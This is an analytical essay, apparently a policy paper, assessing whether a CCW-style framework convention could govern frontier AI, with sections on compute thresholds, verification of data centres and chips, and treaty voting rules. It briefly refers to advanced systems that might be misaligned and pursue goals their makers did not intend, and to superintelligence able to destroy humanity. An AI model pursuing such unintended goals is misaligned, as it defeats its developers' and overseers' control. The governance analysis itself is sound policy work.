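*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) makes the fullest case for a framework convention on AI. It explains that the parent treaty in such a regime usually sets objectives, imposes broad commitments, and creates a standing conference and a secretariat. The CCW is often called a framework convention, as in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), but its main text created no standing bodies and imposes few general commitments. Some of the CCW's failures may therefore come from these omissions rather than from the framework design.

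Villalobos and Maas cite a history of the CCW's Cold War politics to show that a framework treaty can bridge a political split, and they cite Mathews to show that frameworks tend to be poorly implemented. They also mistakenly list the CCW among treaties with strong enforcement, because of an Article XII that lets the parties act to ensure compliance. The CCW has only eleven articles, so they probably meant the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Article XII allows this.

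The most detailed proposal for protocols is in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They want a parent treaty to cover sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future, and they list nine possible protocols. One, on AI safety, would help governments work together to prevent severe risks to the public. Other researchers have built on the proposal, but no government seems to have adopted it as a basis for negotiations.

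The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone further and produced a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) dates the start of the process to spring 2022. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, joined the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

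Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Ratification has been slower. The European Union ratified in May 2026, but signatories including Canada, Israel and Japan have not, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and there is no sign that it has them yet.

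Even in force, this treaty would do little about frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that its article on risk covers AI systems in general and does not address the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed the treaty, but none took on an obligation aimed at such models by doing so. Villalobos and Maas also object to the treaty's exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed.

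### Proposals for binding limits from the start

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its first article bans parties from developing or deploying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "by any means". Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop anyone outside the treaty from building it.

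The drafters explain that their treaty is stronger than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons because it has a different aim. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits a threat that already exists, while theirs is meant to stop one from ever existing, so a single breakout anywhere would defeat it.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a set amount of computing power only under strict outside oversight, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause training if the risks were unacceptable. The idea of a single treaty goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

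A third group of proposals takes a gradual approach without an umbrella treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends national rules tied to computing power, an international agency, a separate agreement on advanced chips and a US-led project with allies. The agency would start by evaluating models and would not pilot data centre inspections until its fifth phase. A reader could accept the first two premises of the argument for a framework and still prefer this plan.

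### Keeping up with the technology

To illustrate the first premise, suppose a treaty requires an audit of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and two years later better methods produce an equally capable model with a tenth of that. The limit would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects better training data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a cap on computing power.

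The CCW's separate protocols let states ban blinding lasers while the talks on mines were failing. But the parties have adopted no new restriction on weapons since 1996, despite thirteen years of talks on autonomous ones.

A defender of frameworks can reply that the consensus rule caused most of this delay. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also belongs to a framework, but a two-thirds vote of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party.

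This is a good defence of frameworks, but the speed of AI is only a reason to avoid a fixed text. It does not favour separate, optional protocols over one adjustable treaty. The ozone treaty keeps up because its parties can change its numerical limits quickly, and a single treaty on AI could let its parties do the same. Finke, for example, imagines one agreement with a cap on computing power that rises in steps as conditions are met.

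### What states already agree on

The second premise is true of AI, as it was of weapons. In 1980 the umbrella treaty let the ban on undetectable fragments pass even though most other proposed bans had no chance. But states agreed to this ban because no army wanted such weapons, and banning what no one wants does not reduce danger much.

Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that states should prohibit some kinds of AI. The resolutions are about as vague as the old ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which has seldom settled an argument about a particular weapon.

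The proposed solution is a hybrid. The parent treaty would contain detailed, enforceable rules wherever states already agree, and protocols would deal with the rest. This would improve on the CCW, which left every rule on weapons to its protocols, provided the agreement exists. But the examples of possible red lines include highly advanced systems that can make longer-range plans or that might be misaligned, meaning that they might pursue goals their makers did not intend. The leading companies are working on such systems, and it is hard to believe that those companies' governments already agree to ban them.

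In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) identifies the lack of red lines on uncontrollable AI as the main gap in global governance, and describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which there is no consensus.

Disagreement can still help a treaty if governments trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. Villalobos and Maas worry that the world could otherwise split into two regimes, one led by the United States and focused on model safety, the other perhaps led by China and focused on sharing benefits. An umbrella treaty could cover both subjects.

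But the CCW's rule on optional acceptance would undo such a trade. Suppose Arland, an invented state that leads in AI, wants strict safety rules, and Belmark, which has few chips, wants access to computing power. They agree to trade one for the other and put each promise in its own protocol. Arland then accepts only the safety protocol, and Belmark only the sharing protocol. Under a rule like the CCW's Article 7, neither protocol would apply between them. To support bargains across issues, a framework would have to require states to accept certain protocols together, which the CCW has never done.

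### Getting the leading powers to join

The best evidence for the third premise is that all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the CCW, though two of them did not join until 1995 and few other states joined in the first decade.

The Council of Europe's treaty has had a similar result so far. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer from before the negotiations, expected a framework convention to leave states significant discretion over how to apply its principles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the signatories. The United States thus signed a treaty with light obligations, but China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

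Villalobos and Maas expect some states to stay out because they had little say in the text. They cite the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India has never joined and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to negotiate it. Taking part in the drafting may matter more to a state's decision to join than how little the treaty requires.

The best reply is that a framework gives its members a seat at later negotiations. Villalobos and Maas report the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's argument that this seat limits other states' ability to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue. China has good reason to want a seat if the alternative is rules written by the United States and its allies. But under the CCW's practice the seat includes a veto, so the powers whose presence makes the treaty worthwhile can also stop it from developing.

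A worldwide treaty may also not be the right way to reach them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November 2026 that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If frontier AI is similarly concentrated, two governments' agreement matters more than that of all the others, and those two might reach it faster by negotiating directly. They would also have to control their companies, which, as Chesterman points out, make many of the decisions about what to build, which safeguards to use, and when to release it.

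### Whether members accept more over time

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the first treaty is meant to be weak. "Stricter over time" could mean three different things, and the CCW has a different record on each.

| Meaning | Record since 1980 |
|---|---|
| States add protocols | Two, on blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants (2003) |
| States strengthen an existing protocol | One, on mines (1996) |
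| States accept protocols they had declined or not yet joined | Fairly common among major powers, but slow |

The parties have added nothing since 2003, and their talks on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions failed.

States have strengthened the Convention's existing rules less often, but one success was substantial. Russia and China eventually accepted the 1996 rules on mines, the best example in the Convention's history of military powers taking on a stricter obligation after joining. The 2001 extension to civil wars also strengthened the rules for the states that accepted it, but Russia has blocked even discussion of the protocol on incendiary weapons.

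The best evidence for the premise comes from individual states that accepted a protocol years after joining the convention. France and the United States each accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons fourteen years after they joined, though Israel has never accepted it.

These cases show that members sometimes accept further obligations, but not necessarily because they are members. The United States, for example, accepted the protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers when its forces already followed them in practice. In the 1990s, concern about landmines brought in new members and led to the stricter mines protocol, so the same campaign may have caused both.

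Time is a more serious problem for AI. Other frameworks have also been slow, as Villalobos and Maas show with dates from the UN's treaty records. The table compares their figures with those for the CCW.

| Parent treaty | Later agreement | Time between the two taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1985) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
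| | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change (1992) | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| CCW (1980) | Blinding lasers; amended mines protocol | 15 years |
| | Explosive remnants | 23 years |

For comparison, Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months. A protocol that arrived ten years after its parent treaty would come after many generations of models.

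Frameworks may not be the only cause of these delays. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argued that states choose a framework when they are already in a political deadlock, which would slow any specific agreement. Stricter treaties on the same subjects might have taken just as long or failed. But this defence does not support the fourth premise, because if states choose a framework when they are deadlocked, signing it does not end the deadlock.

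Villalobos and Maas propose two remedies. The parent treaty could list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. It could also reward members, for example by making access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance. The CCW neither required states to negotiate protocols nor rewarded members.

The rewards seem more likely to work than the deadline. A duty to negotiate by 2028 does not oblige anyone to agree by then, and under a consensus rule the deadline could pass without an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, the fast exception in the table, gave countries a material reason to join by restricting trade in the covered chemicals with countries outside it. The fourth premise is therefore believable for a framework backed by similar pressure, but the CCW gives little reason to expect the same from one that relies on goodwill.

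### Starting with the limit

Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because it ignores what developers may do before states agree. A framework leaves developers unrestricted until governments agree on limits, whereas a treaty like the one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restricts them from the start, until governments agree to lift the limits.

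This difference determines who benefits from a veto. If five states must all agree to change the rules, one reluctant state can stop a treaty with few obligations from gaining more, whereas a cautious state can use the same veto to preserve a cap on computing power if the treaty begins with one. Advocates of a single text can therefore tolerate slow decisions much better than advocates of a framework.

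A weakness of a strict default is that a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke looked at how nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties end, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had served its purpose. They mainly covered states that wanted to leave early. An AI treaty needs better provisions for ending, since a permanent cap would also give up large benefits.

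Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to continue. Parties could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period based on how fast a rival outside the treaty could build a data centre. The CCW requires a year's notice, which is reasonable for mines but would be a long time for a party to an AI treaty to stay bound while a competitor caught up.

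The more basic objection is that the leading powers would not sign. Finke's scenario assumes that they fear advanced AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspectors. Governments that fearful would have little reason to begin with a framework with few obligations. Without that level of fear, probably only states that could not build superintelligence anyway would join a ban on it.

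The case for a framework is strongest when governments are worried enough to talk but not enough to accept limits. The CCW began in that situation, and its military powers gave up very little in the first round. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield et al. could be a compromise because it would let development continue under oversight. But it would need the United States and China to accept outside auditors from the first day, which the CCW has never required of any state.

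### What governments proposed in 2026

No group of governments has begun negotiating a treaty on frontier AI in either form. Chesterman recalls that when the UN considered how to structure AI governance at a summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Most of the 2026 proposals are for voluntary or undefined arrangements.

| Initiative | Legal form |
|---|---|
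| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July | Discussion only |
| US agreement with technology executives, September | Mainly self-regulation |
| Paris Call, November | Principles that leaders and companies sign |
| Guterres's AI Risk Management Framework, November | Not stated |
| Britain's Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Not stated |

GDN Online reported that the Global Dialogue in Geneva was not intended to forge a treaty. It widened participation, however, as 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to Guterres. Executives signed the September agreement at a meeting with President Trump, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). By late November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to President Macron of France. He wanted companies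 to accept its principles as a condition of market access, which is similar to the economic incentive that Villalobos and Maas recommend.

Guterres made his proposal on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Nothing in the proposal shows that he meant a framework convention, and the word "framework" can also refer to a set of recommended practices, as it often does in "risk management framework".

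He was more definite about weapons. The next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently negotiate a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not ask for one on frontier AI. Three days earlier, the CCW's parties had declined to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on advanced AI, had called in its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) for moving the issue to another forum. Løvold reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". That complaint would apply equally to an AI framework that also required consensus.

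Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, has the details). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

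- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail goes beyond anything in the CCW, where outside experts can examine a state's compliance only if that state requests it. But the announcement does not specify whether the compact would be legally binding. The G20 normally issues political declarations rather than treaties, so a declaration is the most likely result. It could become the first stage of a framework, and later protocols could draw on the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish.

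Britain also intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Villalobos and Maas hope that ambitious governments will go beyond a framework's minimum at home, but warn that others may do only what it requires and delay the rest. A government that waits for the international text before legislating does not do even the minimum in the meantime. The G20 also works by consensus, and its members include Russia, China and the United States.

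## Where frontier AI differs from the weapons the Convention covers

The 1980 Convention regulates physical weapons that armies buy, store and fire. Frontier AI is software that companies train in data centres, mostly for civilian customers. These differences affect what a treaty would limit, how many states would need to join, how it would define what it covers, what inspectors could check and whom governments would have to control.

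### Limiting development instead of use

The CCW applies only during armed conflict and occupation, and even its ban on blinding lasers lets a state build and keep them. The main proposals for frontier AI would limit what developers may create in peacetime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the laser protocol as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early, but notes that the protocol does not try to prevent anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident.

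The institute's draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why the limit has to come before the model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which for the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. A government can destroy its landmines in front of witnesses, but it could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model.

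An AI treaty therefore could not copy the Convention's article on scope or rely on restrictions on use. It could keep the structure of separate protocols, and it could ban transfers of chips or model weights, as the laser protocol bans transfers of blinding laser weapons.

A limit on training would still leave gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing rules based on computing power and found that none attaches a duty to inference (running a finished model). Yet a model can often solve harder problems when it runs for longer. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists extra computing power during inference among the advances that led to a solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The institute's draft would let companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation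 of superintelligence very much, but that assumption looks less safe now.

Research is the other gap, because better methods achieve more with the same amount of computation. The institute would also prohibit some research on general-purpose AI, including publishing and teaching it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to verify compliance with such a ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and finds that some of them are not ready for use. The CCW has never required a state to restrict what its scientists may study, and many governments would find such a restriction harder to accept than a limit on chips.

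### One capable state outside

If Arland stops laying undetectable mines, it saves lives even if Belmark keeps laying them. Restraint in AI might only delay development until someone else catches up. The institute estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause.

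AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

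Optional acceptance is therefore a poor fit for a training limit. So is Article 7 of the CCW, under which a party owes restraint only to states bound by the same protocol. An army can follow that rule because it can use a weapon against one enemy and not another. But Arland either trains a model or doesn't, so it cannot observe a training limit toward Corvia but not Belmark.

Optional acceptance would still work for a protocol on reporting incidents, because each new member adds information and a state that stays out does not cancel the benefit to the others.

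Outsiders may also be less of a problem than they seem. A state without advanced chips cannot defeat a training limit by refusing to join, and Barnett thought a small number of uncooperative states might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. How much outsiders matter also depends on the limit's purpose. If the main worry is criminals misusing AI, having fewer developers of powerful models helps even when some remain, but if one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, a single exception is enough to defeat the treaty.

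A treaty could deny non-members the means to develop frontier AI, rather than rely on states to join voluntarily. Under the institute's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities that were developing superintelligence, including those of states that never joined. The drafters consider this threat essential to deterrence. The threat would also create a risk of war over disputed intelligence reports, which no CCW protocol does.

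### Defining what the treaty covers

Developers design a general-purpose model to do many things, so its purpose reveals little about how dangerous it is. Definitions based on what a weapon is designed to do, like those in the CCW's protocols, would therefore not help, and there is no agreed replacement. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* still found no single definition of frontier AI in November 2026.

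The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This description would work poorly as a legal limit, because a model would drop out of the category when a better one appeared, however dangerous it still was.

| Definition by | What regulators measure | Earliest they can know | Main weakness in 2026 |
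|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Calculations used in training | Before training | Better methods need fewer calculations |
| Tested capability | What the finished model can do | After training | The dangerous model already exists |
| Effect | The harm it causes | After use | Too late to prevent a catastrophe |

The institute would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computing power is the available substitute, but it is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, the amount needed falls to a tenth in about two years, and at the fastest in less than seven months.

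Developers can also stay below a threshold by adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model, or running one for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. The institute's draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ calculations.

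Supporters of a limit also disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose outright bans begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ calculations. The lowest threshold is a thousandth of the highest.

Defining AI by its effects is a problem when nobody can safely test for those effects. The institute, for example, defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Its draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a developer could not escape the rule by claiming a different purpose.

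The CCW has one useful model, the numerical standards for mines in Amended Protocol II, which engineers can test mines against. But changing these standards requires a formal amendment, and an AI threshold could be out of date before an amendment took effect. The institute would let the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

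The most practical arrangement is probably to use computing power to decide which training runs need permission, and tests to decide which finished models a company may release. *Beyond Training* also supports computing-power thresholds as a first screen, but not as a complete set of rules.

### What inspectors could check

Checking compliance with most CCW rules means reconstructing a battle. Frontier models are trained in buildings full of expensive chips that use a great deal of electricity, so checking rules on training would be more like inspecting factories for chemical weapons. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a workable scheme for data centres, using special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. Rules on frontier AI may therefore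 be easier to verify than rules on the autonomous weapons that the CCW's parties are discussing.

New chips are the easiest part. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Fewer than 20 plants made cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

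*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspection of chips already in use as highly effective but labour-intensive. Inspectors compare serial numbers with official records, but they can be fooled. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. It alleges that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work. A cheaper method estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to trusted servers.

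A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, timestamped summary of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. A Lawfare article describes how a state could use cryptography to prove the result of an agreed check without revealing the data behind it. In June 2025, secure monitoring built into chips was at least two years away, and in late November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues were still calling for more research and testing (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

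Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measured the size of data centres in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A hundred of these chips fit in a shipping container. Satellite images reliably reveal sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to conceal them. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

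The institute calculated that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. Scaling up that figure shows what a hidden site could do:

| Chips at the site | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless concealed | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 320 years |

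A ban on training above 10²⁴ would thus be easy to break from a site that satellites cannot see. Raising the limit to 10²⁷ would make the ban almost impossible to break from the same site, but would allow a thousand times more training. The institute tries to make the more cautious, lower limit verifiable by requiring any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, though it concedes that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

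Deliberate concealment makes AI chips even harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and a few large hidden sites could hold some of the other 4.5 million.

Outside evaluators could test finished models for dangerous abilities, read training code and check a company's incident records. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that developers' own reports do not replace such oversight. But evaluators can test only the models they know about, and a better way of prompting a model may later reveal an ability they missed. They could support a rule on releasing models, but they could not confirm that nobody had trained another model elsewhere.

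The CCW's system of self-reporting would be far too weak for a limit on AI training. Similar reports would still be useful as declarations for inspectors to check.

### Regulating companies through states

A state that accepts a CCW protocol on mines controls the army that lays them, but most frontier models belong to companies, which cannot join a treaty between states. The CCW's duty to teach its rules to soldiers would therefore have little effect on AI developers. Amended Protocol II is more relevant because it requires governments to punish individuals for some violations, but an AI treaty would need each state to license developers and pay for a regulator.

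States have used domestic law to apply treaties to their own companies before. The United States passed a law in 1998 to do this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

The small number of frontier AI companies makes regulation easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could train a frontier model, and only once or twice a year. It suggested reserving the newest chips, which are scarce, for developers that accept oversight.

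Companies can spread their work across borders. A firm in one country might hire a researcher in a second, who operates chips in a third. The institute's draft would make each of the three governments responsible for the part of the work in its own territory.

Even a powerful government may lack the staff to enforce its rules. The American bureau that enforces chip export controls has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect the $450 million requested for 2027 to fully solve this, and suggest using accredited private auditors. A treaty on frontier AI could require states to have a working regulator before the limit takes effect, which the CCW has never required.

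### Three protocols and a two-protocol minimum

Suppose an AI treaty has three protocols, on incident reporting, model evaluation and training limits, and copies two rules from the CCW. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and each protocol takes effect only after twenty states have accepted it.

Thirty-seven states join. Arland has 50 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Corvia has 30 per cent, and ten other advanced states have 10 per cent between them. These twelve accept only the protocols on reporting and evaluation. The remaining 25 states, which share the last 10 per cent, accept all three protocols.

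Twenty-five states are more than enough for the training limit to take effect, but it covers only 10 per cent of computing power. Arland and Corvia are full parties to the treaty in good standing and can still train whatever they like. If none of the 25 has enough chips to reach the limit, it changes nothing, much like the CCW's ban on undetectable fragments.

Suppose the treaty makes the training limit compulsory for every member. If all 37 states still join, the limit covers everything. If Arland and Corvia stay out, it covers only 20 per cent, and the treaty also loses their incident reports and evaluations.

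In a third version, the limit is optional again but takes effect only when at least twenty states that together hold at least 80 per cent of computing power have accepted it. The 25 willing states hold too little computing power, so the limit does not take effect yet. Arland can accept it early without fear of being bound while Corvia is not. If both eventually accept, the limit takes effect and covers 90 per cent of computing power.

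| Rule for the training limit | What the leading states do | Share under reporting and evaluation | Share under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, twenty states | All twelve decline it | 100% | 10% |
| Compulsory | All twelve join | 100% | 100% |
| Compulsory | Arland and Corvia stay out | 20% | 20% |
| Optional, 80% of computing power | All twelve decline it | 100% | 0% |
| Optional, 80% of computing power | Arland and Corvia accept it | 100% | 90% |

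The 80 per cent condition gives a veto to Arland and Corvia, the only states with more than 20 per cent of computing power. Lowering it to 60 per cent would remove Corvia's veto, but the limit could then bind Arland while Corvia, its closest rival, stayed out, so Arland would probably refuse. The veto is easier to defend than the CCW's because it belongs only to states that could defeat the limit by staying out.

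The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar condition. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which did not decide until 2004.

Computing power is harder to count than past emissions. Negotiators would have to decide whether a chip in Belmark owned by a company from Arland counts towards Belmark's share or Arland's. They would also need a rule for withdrawals, since the limit could remain in force even after Corvia, with 30 per cent of the computing power, had left.

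### What the drafters would have to choose

The compulsory core should at least include declarations of chips and data centres, because neither inspectors nor an 80 per cent condition could work without them. It could also include incident reporting and evaluation. The harder choice is whether every member must also accept the training limit in advance, which would take effect only once enough computing power is covered. Requiring this would settle the text before a leading state could weaken it in later talks, but it might keep some states from joining.

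Drafters must also decide who can adopt a new protocol or change a threshold. The CCW gives every party a veto. The institute's draft gives these decisions to a council that would begin with only the United States and China, and amendments the two agreed on would bind everyone else. That is faster, but other governments would be giving two foreign powers control over their own companies. A possible compromise is to require a two-thirds majority that includes the states with the most computing power.

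To verify compliance, the institute wants American and Chinese inspectors to work alongside an international technical body, which would give each country evidence it can trust. But a short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need both countries' consent, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which stopping such an inspection takes a three-quarters vote, would work better.

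The leading states might refuse any treaty this demanding. The institute itself accepted in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The treaty's exit clause would not make joining more attractive, since a state that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

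Diplomacy between the United States and China in 2026 was only slightly encouraging. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI as a result of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but that Washington had not issued a matching statement. By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

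The objection is a good reason not to make reporting and evaluation depend on accepting the limit. It is a weaker reason to copy the CCW's rules for the limit itself, because in the example Arland and Corvia both join the treaty under those rules, but neither is restricted. A condition based on computing power would remove one reason to refuse the limit, the fear of being bound alone, but it would not persuade a government that simply wants to stay ahead.

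The institute also outlines a gradual approach in which the United States and China would start with joint declarations, and later exchange data on their data centres and give notice of large training runs. Governments could begin these steps without agreeing on a limit. But a company might train a dangerous model in the meantime, and a later protocol could not ensure that every copy was deleted.
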